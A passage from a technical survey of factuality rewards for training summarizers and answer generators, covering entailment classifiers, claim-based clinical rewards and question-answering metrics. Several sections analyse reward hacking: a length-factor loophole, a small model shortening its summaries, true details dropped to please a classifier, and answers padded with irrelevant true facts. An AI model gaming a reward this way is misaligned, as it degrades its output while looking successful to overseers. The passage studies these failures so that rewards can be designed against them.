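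$$\text{Entail}=\frac{|S|}{|G|}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e(G,s_i),$$

where $|S|$ and $|G|$ are the lengths in tokens (words and punctuation marks). The whole reference is the premise, because one generated sentence may condense several reference sentences. Comparing sentences in pairs worked less well, as did comparing one whole summary with the other.

Pasunuru and Bansal checked the claims of a generated summary against the human-written summary instead of the article. They reasoned that the human-written summary follows from the article, so anything that follows from that summary also follows from the article. Using the full article as the premise performed worse, most likely because the classifier had never been trained on such long premises.

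The argument fails when the reference contains something that is not in the article, as most XSum references do. Headline data show a milder sign of the same problem. *Ensure the Correctness of the Summary* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) measured how strongly each source sentence entailed its human-written headline, and the average was 0.72. Part of the shortfall is probably classifier error, but some may be unsupported detail. A summarizer that repeats an unsupported detail from the reference gets full credit for it under Entail.

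Even with a perfect reference, the argument only covers statements that follow from it. Entail uses only the probability of the entailment label, so it treats a true addition much like a contradiction. Suppose the article reports winds of 90 miles an hour and the reference does not. A summary sentence reporting those winds would be true, but its correct label is neutral, so it would probably get almost no reward. The same is true of a sentence saying that no schools closed, if the reference says some did. In practice, Entail partly rewards choosing the same facts as the reference, which ROUGE already encourages.

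### Short sentences and the length factor

Pasunuru and Bansal added the factor $|S|/|G|$ because very short sentences got misleadingly high entailment scores. One reason is that removing a detail from a true statement usually leaves a true statement, so "Schools closed" is more likely to be entailed than "The storm closed two schools in Leeds".

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) describe another reason, bias in the training data, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Crowdworkers often wrote true captions by deleting words or replacing them with vaguer ones. As a result, 60% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI have seven tokens or fewer, and about half of all hypotheses with five or fewer are entailments, although the three labels are equally common overall. Words like "some" and "outdoors" are also associated with entailment, and words like "no" and "never"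 with contradiction. That bias would help a classifier reject "no schools", but it could also lower the score of a true sentence such as "No one was hurt".

These cues are often enough to predict the label without the premise. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label would give about 35%. When Gururangan and colleagues tested the model designed by Parikh and colleagues on only the MultiNLI examples that the simple classifier got wrong, its accuracy fell from 72.0% to 55.8%. An entailment reward may therefore depend partly on how a sentence is phrased, regardless of the reference's content.

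The length factor removes the advantage of a very short summary, but the published formula does not cap this factor. With a 60-token reference, a 60-token summary with an average entailment probability of 0.9 scores 0.9, while a 120-token summary with an average of 0.5 scores 1.0.

The factor also undoes the averaging. If all $n$ sentences have the same length $\ell$, then $|S|=n\ell$ and

$$\text{Entail}=\frac{n\ell}{|G|}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e(G,s_i)=\frac{\ell}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e(G,s_i).$$

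When sentences are equally long, multiplying their average entailment probability by the length ratio makes the score proportional to the sum of the probabilities. An extra sentence therefore can't lower the score, even if it is false, and repeating a well-supported sentence raises it as much as adding an equally well-supported new one. When lengths vary, a sentence with an entailment probability of zero raises the score if it is longer than the average of the others. For example, three 20-token sentences with probabilities of 0.9 score 0.9 against a 60-token reference. Adding a false 30-token sentence with a probability of zero lowers the average to 0.675 but raises the length ratio to 1.5, so the score rises to 1.01.

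This is an inference from the formula. Pasunuru and Bansal do not report that their model exploited the loophole, and their setup gave it little opportunity to. The model generated at most 100 tokens, which rules out the 120-token summary but not the 90-token one. Reinforcement learning used only 5,000 training examples and a learning rate of one millionth, a thousandth of the rate used to first train the summarizer. The mixed loss also kept some imitation, but with a weight of only 0.0001. Longer training would have given the model more opportunity to find the loophole. Capping the length ratio at 1 would remove the incentive to write summaries longer than the reference.

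Testing entailment in both directions discourages omissions more directly. Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, argue that a good summary should be equivalent to its reference, so each should entail the other. "Schools closed" would fail because it omits the storm, the number and the city, and so does not entail the reference. This test is stricter about omissions than a length ratio, which counts words regardless of their meaning. The test would also penalize a summary for choosing different facts than the reference does.

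Chen and Eger tested entailment as a metric, without training a summarizer on it. They copied a text, introduced an error such as an added negation or a wrong number, and checked whether each metric preferred a correct paraphrase to the faulty copy. ROUGE and BLEU did no better than chance, while the entailment metrics did much better. Entailment also outperformed existing summarization metrics on ordinary benchmarks. These results make it a promising reward, but a good metric can still be a poor reward, as RadGraph F1 was for radiology reports.

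### A classifier that ignores word order

Entailment does best on the planted errors, but a different set of tests shows a weakness in the design that Pasunuru and Bansal used. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) wrote pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the hypothesis doesn't follow. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" is paired with "The doctor paid the actor". The basic version of the design by Parikh and colleagues was right on 72% of ordinary MultiNLI examples but on only 1% of these pairs, because it almost always chose entailment.

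A classifier that ignores word order could judge a summary less accurately than ROUGE-L does. If the reference is "police arrested the mayor on Tuesday", the summary "the mayor arrested police on Tuesday" has a ROUGE-L of 0.67, because its longest common subsequence has four of the six words. The classifier would give that summary the same score as an exact copy. In the captioning work, Pasunuru and Bansal used the version with the extra step for word order, so their summarization classifier may have been somewhat less vulnerable. In 2019, BERT, a much stronger language model, reached 84% on MultiNLI but still only 16% on the misleading pairs.

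McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the training data. MultiNLI has 2,158 examples in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise and the hypothesis follows, but only 261 in which the words overlap this way and it does not follow. When they added misleading pairs to the training data, BERT learned to reject new pairs built on the same sentence patterns. The basic version of the older design still got only 26% of the word-overlap pairs right because it could not represent word order.

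*Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (2020) adapts the entailment classifier to radiology. It rewards a report for naming the same medical entities as the reference, then uses the classifier to check that the descriptions of those entities are consistent. In *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (2022), Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues pointed out that such methods still relied on hand-written rules and on entity recognition that was not specific to chest X-rays. They used RadGraph as the reward instead.

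### Results of training on Entail alone

The classifier used for Entail reached 74.5% accuracy on MultiNLI, close to the best available at the time. Individual human annotators agree with the majority label 88.7% of the time. Pasunuru and Bansal compared the summarizer trained with the Entail reward with the imitation and ROUGE-L models on CNN/Daily Mail.

| Measure | Imitation only | ROUGE-L reward | Entail reward |
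|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 39.41 | 39.99 | 39.53 |
| ROUGE-L | 36.07 | 36.66 | 36.44 |
| METEOR | 18.27 | 18.93 | 20.15 |
| Average entailment score | 27.21% | 28.23% | 28.98% |
| New three-word sequences | 5.58% | 6.57% | 6.56% |

Compared with imitation, training on Entail raised the entailment score by 1.77 points, and training on ROUGE-L raised it by 1.02. The 0.75-point difference is statistically significant but small, and it is weak evidence for Entail for the same reason that the tagger's measure was weak evidence for ROUGESal.

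The premise was the reference summary, and a CNN/Daily Mail summarizer can copy true sentences from the article about facts that the reference's bullet points omit. An average of 29% therefore does not mean that the other 71% of the content was false. Pasunuru and Bansal found a similar pattern when they used the article as the premise, though they had already judged the classifier less suited to such long texts.

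The METEOR gain is larger and doesn't depend on the classifier. Besides word stems and synonyms, METEOR gives credit for known paraphrases, as Denkowski and Lavie (2014) explain in *Meteor Universal*. It also gives more weight to content words than to words like "the", and lowers the score when the matches are scattered or out of order. It combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

$$F=\frac{PR}{\alpha P+(1-\alpha)R},$$

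with $\alpha=0.85$ for English, so recall counts far more than precision.

Higher METEOR without higher ROUGE could mean that the model expressed the reference's content in different words, or that the summaries got longer. Suppose a 60-word summary matches 24 words of a 60-word reference. ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.40, and so is $F$ if all matches are exact and all words have equal weight. If the summary grows to 90 words with 30 matches, ROUGE-1 F1 stays at 0.40 but $F$ rises to 0.47. Longer summaries are a plausible explanation because Entail rewards length directly, but Pasunuru and Bansal do not report summary lengths. The saliency reward has no such length factor and still raised METEOR to 19.84, so a large gain is possible without rewarding length directly.

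METEOR can't show whether the summaries became more truthful because, like ROUGE, it would give a high score to "The storm closed no schools in Leeds". Human ratings could have shown this, but there are none for the model trained on Entail alone.

### Training on headlines with the source as premise

Li and colleagues did collect human judgments of correctness. Their task was to turn one long news sentence into a headline, and the source was short enough to serve as the premise. The entailment reward for a generated headline $y$, given source $x$ and reference $y^*$, is

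$$s(x,y,y^*)=\min\{e(x,y),\,e(x,y^*)\}.$$

The reference sets only an upper limit on the reward. If the source doesn't support the reference, every headline for that source gets a low reward, so a bad training pair has less influence.

Their main method made random edits to the reference headline, gave more weight to edited versions with a higher entailment reward, and trained the model to imitate them. Because these examples were edited references rather than headlines sampled from the model, they stayed close to human writing, which probably made the classifier harder to exploit. Part of the summarizer was also trained to classify entailment, alternating between that and summarization.

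A comparison experiment used ordinary reinforcement learning with either entailment or ROUGE-2 as the reward. Training on entailment gave a ROUGE-2 score of 23.31, compared with 22.97 from training on ROUGE-2 itself and 22.28 for the imitation model. This is better evidence that the reward helps than a rise in the entailment score, because ROUGE doesn't use the entailment classifier.

Five postgraduates judged whether headlines for 500 test sentences contained wrong information. They marked 60.6% of the basic model's headlines as correct, 69.4% after a change to the network that helped it filter the source, and 74.2% after the entailment methods were also added. The entailment methods therefore added 4.8 percentage points, or 24 headlines out of 500. The final model combined the reward with the classification task, and the judges did not evaluate either one separately.

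The model with both entailment methods also used fewer words that were not in the source, and copying is a simple way to avoid errors. Its headlines could still leave out the main point. One source sentence was about a New York taxi driver who said he never thought of keeping the diamond rings a passenger had left in his trunk. The model's headline said only that diamond rings had been found in a suitcase. The source entails that, but the headline omits the driver. Li and colleagues suggested adding ROUGE-2 to the reward to address such omissions.

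## Entailment rewards that check the summary against the source document

In the headline-generation experiments by Li and colleagues, the source was a single sentence, much like the premises entailment classifiers were trained on. A classifier that worked reliably on whole articles would measure faithfulness directly, without a human-written summary. An early test of this idea found that the available classifiers weren't good enough.

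### Choosing among candidate summaries

*Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro et al., 2019) first measured how often summarizers make factual errors. Crowdworkers compared 100 CNN/Daily Mail summaries from each of three systems with the source articles, and a summary counted as incorrect if any of its sentences was. An older system got 8% wrong, while two newer ones, which rephrased more and had higher ROUGE scores, got 25% and 26% wrong. The errors often joined a subject and an object from different parts of a sentence. For example, one article mentioned Prince George and said that the duchess was expecting her second child, but the summary read "prince george is due to give birth to her second child".

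Falke and colleagues then used entailment to choose among finished summaries instead of training on it. This is an easier job than serving as a reward, because the summarizer has no chance to adapt to the classifier's mistakes. If $e(d,s_j)$ is the probability that article sentence $d$ entails summary sentence $s_j$, the score of a summary $S$ with $n$ sentences, given the article $D$, is

$$\sigma(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{d\in D}e(d,s_j).$$

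Each summary sentence gets the entailment score of the article sentence that supports it best, and the summary's reward is the average of these scores. The reward doesn't account for length, so one well-supported sentence can score as high as a full summary.

The main test used 107 articles, each with five candidate summaries. At least one summary was correct and at least one was incorrect, so a perfect classifier would always rank a correct one first. Each example in a second test paired one article sentence with two summary sentences covering the same content, one correct and one incorrect.

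| Ranked by | Incorrect summary ranked first | Wrong sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizer's own order | 42.1% | – |
| Random order | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Design by Parikh and colleagues | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| SSE | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| BERT | 28.0% | 35.9% |
| Humans | – | 16.1% |

The design that Pasunuru and Bansal used for their Entail reward did no better than random order, although the version tested was 86.4% accurate on SNLI. Only BERT helped much, and it still left two thirds of the errors. On the test set, Falke and colleagues used ESIM to choose among 100 candidates per article, and the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. ESIM clearly didn't help, but the difference is too small to show that it did harm, since 11 summaries got better and 14 got worse. Choosing from 100 candidates instead of five also makes it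 more likely that one has a wrongly high score.

The classifiers also did poorly on single pairs of sentences, so long articles were only part of the problem. One source sentence said that a home "built for" a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. All five classifiers assigned an entailment probability of at least 96% to a summary saying the home was built for inspection. Almost every word of that summary is in the source, so this is the weakness McCoy and colleagues found in classifiers that rely on shared words. Falke and colleagues also point out that the training data contained little news.

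Splitting the article into sentences causes further problems. The score is the maximum over all the article's sentences, so a single mistaken match is enough to give a false claim a high score. A true summary sentence that combines facts from two article sentences may not follow from either one alone.

### Classifiers that can handle documents

Giving the whole article to a classifier trained on sentences also often worked badly, according to the review of earlier work in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026). Later scorers divide the document differently or learn from longer evidence. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026) describes three that are now common.

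SummaC still compares sentences in pairs, but one version learns how to combine all the scores for a summary sentence instead of taking only the highest, so a single spurious match affects the result less. AlignScore splits the document into overlapping passages of about 350 tokens. It was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including entailment, fact verification and question answering. MiniCheck was trained on examples that GPT-4 wrote so that each claim required checking several facts against several sentences. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck that checks each summary sentence against the entire document.

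Larger models also helped. By 2022, researchers had an entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters, about 100 times as many as the BERT model that Falke and colleagues tested. It was trained on ANLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool earlier classifiers. It did well at detecting factual errors in summaries, even though its training data contained no examples of such errors.

### A reward with no reference summary

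Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used this classifier as a reward. They worked mainly on XSum and started from a summarizer trained by imitation. The classifier's premise is the whole article $x$ and its hypothesis is the whole generated summary $y$. If $e(x,y)$ is the entailment probability, the total reward is

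$$R(x,y)=(1-\alpha)\log e(x,y)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

The second term is the KL penalty, where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\rho$ is the imitation model it started from. The classifier can only score a finished sentence, so the model receives the entailment reward only at the last word. The reward uses neither ROUGE nor a reference summary. References still influence training indirectly, because $\rho$ learned to summarize by imitating them and the penalty keeps $\pi$ near $\rho$.

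The logarithm makes the reward most sensitive to summaries with very low entailment probabilities. Going from 0.01 to 0.1 earns as much as going from 0.1 to 1. It also gives a simple formula for the model that would earn the highest possible average reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\rho(y\mid x)\,e(x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

The ideal model takes the probabilities of the imitation model and multiplies each by a power of the entailment probability. Roit and colleagues trained one version with $\alpha=0.1$, which makes the exponent 9, and a more cautious version with $\alpha=0.2$, which makes it 4. (They also sampled summaries at different temperatures, so the penalty is not the only difference between the versions.)

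The formula shows how strongly the reward can favor leaving out details. Suppose two summaries are equally probable under the imitation model and differ only in that one includes an extra detail. The shorter summary has an entailment probability of 0.95, and the longer one has 0.76. With $\alpha=0.1$, the ideal model produces the shorter summary about seven times as often as the longer one, and with $\alpha=0.2$, about two and a half times as often. Actual training stops well before this ideal, but it also favors the shorter summary, whether or not the detail is true.

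### What the reward did on XSum

Roit and colleagues asked three raters to judge each summary of 100 test articles. The raters answered yes or no to whether a summary was understandable, whether the article supported all of it, whether it captured a main idea, and whether it was concise. Roit and colleagues told them to answer no for even a slight failure. The table gives the results for summarizers with 11 billion parameters. The filtered model learned by imitation from only the 60% of training pairs that the classifier accepted.

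| Summaries | Entailed (classifier) | Supported (raters) | Main idea (raters) | Concise (raters) | ROUGE-1 | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Imitation, filtered data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha=0.2$ | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha=0.1$ | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 41.8 | 17.7 |
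| XSum references | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% | – | – |

The share of summaries that raters found fully supported more than doubled, and nearly all remained understandable (98.7%, compared with 99.0% for imitation). This evidence is much stronger than that for the reference-based Entail reward, which had no human ratings of its own. The filtered model used the same classifier but gained only four points. Filtering removes bad examples, but reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of the model's own errors.

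With $\alpha=0.1$, the classifier's figure rose by 30.7 points and the raters' figure by 29.3. These near-equal gains suggest that most of the improvement was real, since a summarizer that mainly exploited the classifier should have raised the classifier's figure much more than the raters'. The score from Q², an automatic question-answering metric that was not part of the reward, also rose from 41.1 to 54.8.

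After training, the classifier accepted 94.7% of the summaries, while the raters accepted only 56.6%, a gap of 38 points. The gap was 37 points before training, so training didn't create it. Part of it reflects the strict instructions given to the raters, who all agreed on whether the source supported the summary in only 60% of the examples. The rest comes from errors the classifier misses, which training on its score can't remove.

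The gap also matters more as the summaries improve. Before training, raters found 72.7% of summaries unsupported, and given its overall results, the classifier must have accepted at least half of these. After training, raters found 43.4% unsupported, and by the same calculation the classifier accepted at least 88% of them. These estimates are rough, because the classifier scored the full test set and the raters saw only 100 articles, but they suggest that the reward could penalize few of the remaining errors.

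The 3.5-point fall in ROUGE-1 is poor evidence of lower quality because the references are themselves flawed. Raters found only 23.6% of them supported by their articles, a smaller share than for the summaries from any of the trained models. This is because XSum uses an article's opening sentence as the reference and the rest as the source document, so a name or number that appears only in the opening has no support in the source. A model that imitates these references learns to add such details without having seen them, and its ROUGE score rises when a guess matches. The classifier accepted 60% of the training references, another sign that it is lenient.

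On a dataset of Reddit posts, the classifier already accepted 94.1% of the imitation model's summaries. Training with the entailment reward raised this to 99.4% and lowered ROUGE-1 only slightly, from 36.8 to 36.6. Roit and colleagues also compared their model with the summarizer that Stiennon and colleagues had trained on human preferences. The classifier accepted 94.6% of that summarizer's output. The entailment model scored higher on this measure, which it was trained to maximize, and about three points higher on Q², but Roit and colleagues did not ask people which model's summaries they preferred.

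### Omission as repair and as shortcut

The clearest exploit appeared when Roit and colleagues trained summarizers of three sizes with the same settings. The smallest, with 220 million parameters, raised its entailment score by cutting its summaries to about half the length of the references. The two larger ones, with 770 million and 11 billion parameters, hardly changed the length of their summaries. Roit and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is a weaker safeguard when the starting model is small, because such a model doesn't give uninformative summaries a low enough probability. The same small model didn't collapse in another run with different settings, where its summaries averaged 17.7 tokens, down from 20.5.

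The largest model also dropped details, though less drastically. For the version with $\alpha=0.2$, Roit and colleagues compared summaries of the same article at successive points in training and examined 60 cases where the classifier's decision had changed, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 cases, the summary had lost a detail such as a place, a time or a reason. One summary said that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter", while a later version said only that they had been arrested. In 13 cases, a vaguer phrase replaced a specific one. For example, astronauts who had "landed in Florida" later "returned to Earth". In 16 cases, the main claim changed. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

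The imitation model had learned from references full of unsupported details, so many of the details it added were probably wrong, and removing them improved its summaries. But the reward also rises when a summary drops a true detail that the classifier has trouble confirming, because such a detail lowers the entailment probability just as a false one does.

The ratings suggest that the largest model mostly made repairs, since more of its summaries captured a main idea. Some of that gain may come from the gain in support, though, because the instructions told raters to answer no if errors hid the main idea. The ratings would also miss some of the damage, because a summary can capture the main idea and omit everything else a reader would want, and none of the four questions covered such omissions. Conciseness ratings rise almost automatically when details disappear, because raters marked down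 any summary with a detail that wasn't central. Failing to check for missing details is a small problem for one-sentence news summaries but would be a serious one for a doctor's notes.

Most of the errors that remained after training were added details. A majority of raters marked 39 of the 100 summaries from the $\alpha=0.1$ model as unsupported. In 28 of these, the summary had added a small detail such as a name, number, place or job title, and the classifier had accepted most of them. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. He had been an ambassador, but the article never mentioned his job. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier draws on facts it learned in training, so it accepts a true statement even if the article doesn't contain it. Training a summarizer against such a classifier does little to stop it from adding background knowledge, and some of what it adds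 will be wrong.

### Rewards for support alone

Later work on news summaries found the same tendency to drop details. Ye and colleagues had each summarizer write two similar summaries of the same document and scored both with SummaC and with SBERTScore, which measures how close the summary's sentences are in meaning to the document's. They kept a pair only if both scorers preferred the same summary, which removed 27% to 37% of the pairs. They then trained on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one in each pair and needs no separate reward model.

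Requiring the two scorers to agree is meant to make them harder to exploit, since a summary with an error would have to score well on both, and they work on different principles. For BART, a 2019 summarizer with 406 million parameters, the average AlignScore on XSum rose from 61.9 to 86.6. Preferences from SummaC alone gave 79.7, and combining the scorers without removing disagreements gave 78.5. AlignScore was not used to label the pairs, so the increase is fairly good evidence that the source documents support the summaries better. Newer models had less room to improve, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model went from 86.1 to 88.7.

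Ye and colleagues did not reward summaries for covering the document. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the new summaries with those of the starting models on informativeness, coherence and legibility as well as factuality. It preferred the new summaries in 51.4% of comparisons for BART on XSum, but in only 39% to 47% for the other seven combinations of model and dataset. It described the starting models' summaries as more detailed and the new ones as more abstract. Ye and colleagues regard some of the lost detail as unnecessary and see the change as a trade-off. When they used the scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, the models often lost their general abilities unless both the summarizer and the scorer were large. This fits what happened to the smallest model in Roit and colleagues' experiments.

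A support reward needs less computation if it checks only names. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) describes a system by Katwe and colleagues that trains BART to produce meeting summaries whose named entities match the source. This could catch an invented person or place, but it would miss the sentence about Prince George giving birth, because the article mentions him.

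### Adding a reward for completeness

Omissions matter more in medical notes, where an accurate note can still leave out an allergy. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to turn doctor-patient conversations into notes. GPT-4o extracts a list of short claims from the conversation. For each generated note, it then measures precision (the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports) and recall (the share of the conversation's claims that the note includes). The reward is 10 times the F1 score of the two.

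A very short note scores low on this reward. If a conversation contains 50 claims and the note's only claim is one of them, precision is 1 but recall is 0.02, so F1 is 0.04. Training raised precision from 0.84 to 0.90 and recall from 0.65 to 0.69. On conversations from a different dataset, precision rose from 0.89 to 0.91 and recall from 0.65 to 0.70.

These scores come from the same method as the reward, so Jhaveri and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare the notes on the second dataset. GPT-5 rated the trained model better for completeness and brevity, and found fewer omissions and unsupported statements in its notes. But when asked which note was more factual, it chose the two models about equally often. The evidence is therefore stronger for better coverage than for better faithfulness.

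One version of the reward gave zero to notes with an F1 below 0.6. The model trained with it reached almost the same scores in two passes through the training data instead of three. The threshold works only if the model is already fairly good, because GRPO compares notes written for the same conversation. If all of them fall below 0.6, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from that conversation.

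In *ASCRIBE*, Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026) provide a direct comparison with ROUGE. They used GRPO with several rewards to train a small Gemma model to write notes from Thai medical conversations. Language-model judges measured how many statements in each note the conversation supported and how many facts from the conversation the note covered.

| Reward | Statements supported | Facts covered | ROUGE-L |
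|---|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | 84.7 | 38.4 | 0.318 |
| ROUGE-L | 86.8 | 33.9 | 0.349 |
| Support and completeness | 83.5 | 61.4 | 0.229 |
| Support, completeness and reasoning | 87.1 | 62.1 | 0.277 |

Training on ROUGE-L produced notes that were slightly better supported but left out two thirds of the facts. Anyone who checked only for unsupported statements would have concluded that ROUGE worked well. Rewarding support and completeness together raised coverage by 23 points but reduced support by about one point. It also lowered ROUGE-L by more than a quarter, even though physicians had written the reference notes.

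The version in the last row regains the lost support. It first lists the facts in the conversation and labels each with one of six levels of clinical importance, and it earns further rewards for getting the list and the labels right. Asking for the list in the prompt accounts for 1.3 points of the 3.6-point gain in support, and the extra rewards account for the rest. The main weakness, which Kalavantavanich and colleagues acknowledge, is that the same two judges supplied both the rewards and the results. The table also covers only 50 conversations, and physicians have not yet tried the notes in practice.

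A reward for completeness creates the opposite incentive, to include everything. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarize an AI agent's earlier interactions so that it can remember them. Another model tries to reconstruct hidden parts of the history from the summary, and a judge scores the reconstruction for precision and recall. The easiest way to score well would be to keep nearly all of the history, so the reward subtracts a penalty for length:

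$$R(S)=Q(S)-\lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}},$$

where $Q(S)$ is the quality of the reconstruction, $|S|$ is the length of the summary and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length. The weight $\lambda$ then decides how much detail is worth keeping, which the support reward alone left to the KL penalty.

Support from the source is the main goal in the other systems, but Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) use it as a safeguard in *MaxIM*. Their main reward for an agent's memory is usefulness, meaning how well the summary lets another model predict something the agent will need, such as the answer to a later question. They argue that rewarding usefulness alone would encourage fabrication, because a summarizer could write plausible text that points to the right answer without having found it in the source. They therefore add a reward for consistency, which is high when the new summary depends closely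 on the previous summary and the latest input.

### Lessons from long answers

The most detailed test of what to combine with a factuality reward comes from question answering. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write long answers to factual questions. There is no source document, so an automatic checker splits each answer into claims and looks for evidence with a web search. With $T$ claims in total and $F$ of them supported, the reward is

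$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{preferred}].$$

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. The third term is meant to keep answers relevant, and adds $\mu$ if a language-model judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's. Chen and colleagues tested different weights on six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

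| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

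Chen and colleagues warn that a reward for precision makes answers shorter, but here it increased the number of supported claims. The 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero may be part of the reason, because it makes the first term mildly reward detail as well as precision. An answer with one claim, fully supported, scores 0.5, while an answer with nine claims, all supported, scores 0.9.

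After training on precision, the model's answers lost to the untrained model's more often than they won. Adding the reward for detail made this worse, even though precision and the number of supported claims both rose. The model had learned to exploit the reward in a different way, by including true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, it answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes by naming his profession, saying that details of his work were hard to find, and then listing facts about immigration law.

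The relevance term corrected this, and the main model uses it with the weight on detail set to zero. That model's win rate is better evidence than usual because the judge was a small Llama model in training and GPT-4o in the final test, though no people rated the answers.

A summary can't go as far off topic as these answers, because every supported claim has to come from the source document. But a summarizer could still fill its summary with minor facts that are easy to get right, which would raise both precision and a simple count of supported claims. Rewarding recall helps only if the list of claims to cover leaves out the minor ones or gives them less weight.

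*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a medical model that answers questions and interviews patients, has a reward designed to prevent this kind of padding. If a response has two false claims out of ten, its error rate is 20%, and adding ten trivial true claims halves it. The reward therefore groups claims that repeat each other and weights each group by its importance to the response, so trivial additions do little to offset a serious error. It also adjusts the factuality penalty according to how well the model did on the medical task.

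Other systems use simpler combinations. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a general reward model for answer quality and a penalty for length. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) checks whether the evidence entails each step of a model's reasoning, averages the results, and adds a reward for a correct final answer. A model could raise its average by adding obviously true steps, but these would not increase the reward for the final answer.

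## Question-answering rewards built from the human-written summary

A question-answering reward tends to fall when a summary leaves something out, whereas an entailment reward tends to rise because a vaguer claim is easier to support. A program generates questions about the important facts, a trained model answers them using only the summary, and the reward depends on how many answers are right. If a fact is missing, its question should go unanswered. Most early versions generated their questions from the reference summary because a human writer had already chosen which facts to include.

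### Turning a summary into questions

Most of these rewards use cloze questions. A program removes a name, a subject or object, or the main verb from a reference sentence, and the answerer fills the blank using the generated summary. The table shows four questions made from "The storm closed two schools in Leeds" and the answers a simple answerer would find in two of the summaries scored earlier with ROUGE.

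| Question | Correct answer | "The storm closed no schools in Leeds" | "Severe weather shut a pair of Leeds schools" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The storm closed two schools in ___ | Leeds | Leeds | Leeds |
| The ___ closed two schools in Leeds | storm | storm | weather |
| The storm ___ two schools in Leeds | closed | closed | shut |
| The storm closed two ___ in Leeds | schools | schools | schools |

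If only exact matches count, the contradiction scores four out of four and the fair paraphrase scores two out of four. The reward doesn't detect the contradiction because the program didn't remove the word "two". A cloze reward's ability to detect errors therefore depends on which words the program removes and how it compares the answers.

*Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization* (Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad, 2019) introduced APES, the percentage of cloze questions that an answerer gets right from the generated summary. The questions come from CNN/Daily Mail, which suited the metric well because it began as a question-answering dataset with 1,384,887 cloze questions. Other researchers later rebuilt the bullet points from these questions to use as reference summaries.

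One article, about the soccer club Bolton, has three questions. One asks which goalkeeper got a new contract, and the other two each ask for one of the two players fined after a drinking incident. A summary that covered only the contracts scored 0.33, and one that also mentioned the fines scored 1.00. The fines accounted for two thirds of the score because the sentence about them contained two names, whether or not they were twice as important as the contracts.

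The answerer got 85.5% of questions right from the reference summaries and 38.2% from the output of a well-known summarizer. When Eyal and colleagues put the words of the reference summaries in random order, the answerer still got 30.9% right. APES is clearly more sensitive to word order than ROUGE-1, which gives the scrambled text a perfect 100, but the scrambled text still scored about four fifths as high as the summarizer's output. Listing names is a less promising way to exploit the metric, because each extra name gives the answerer another wrong answer to choose.

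### A metric for systems and a reward for summaries

On 204 documents about investigations and trials, APES correlated slightly better than ROUGE-L (0.608 versus 0.599) with the Pyramid method, in which people count the facts a summary shares with several references. Eyal and colleagues chose this topic because the summaries in the rest of the collection contained too few names to ask about.

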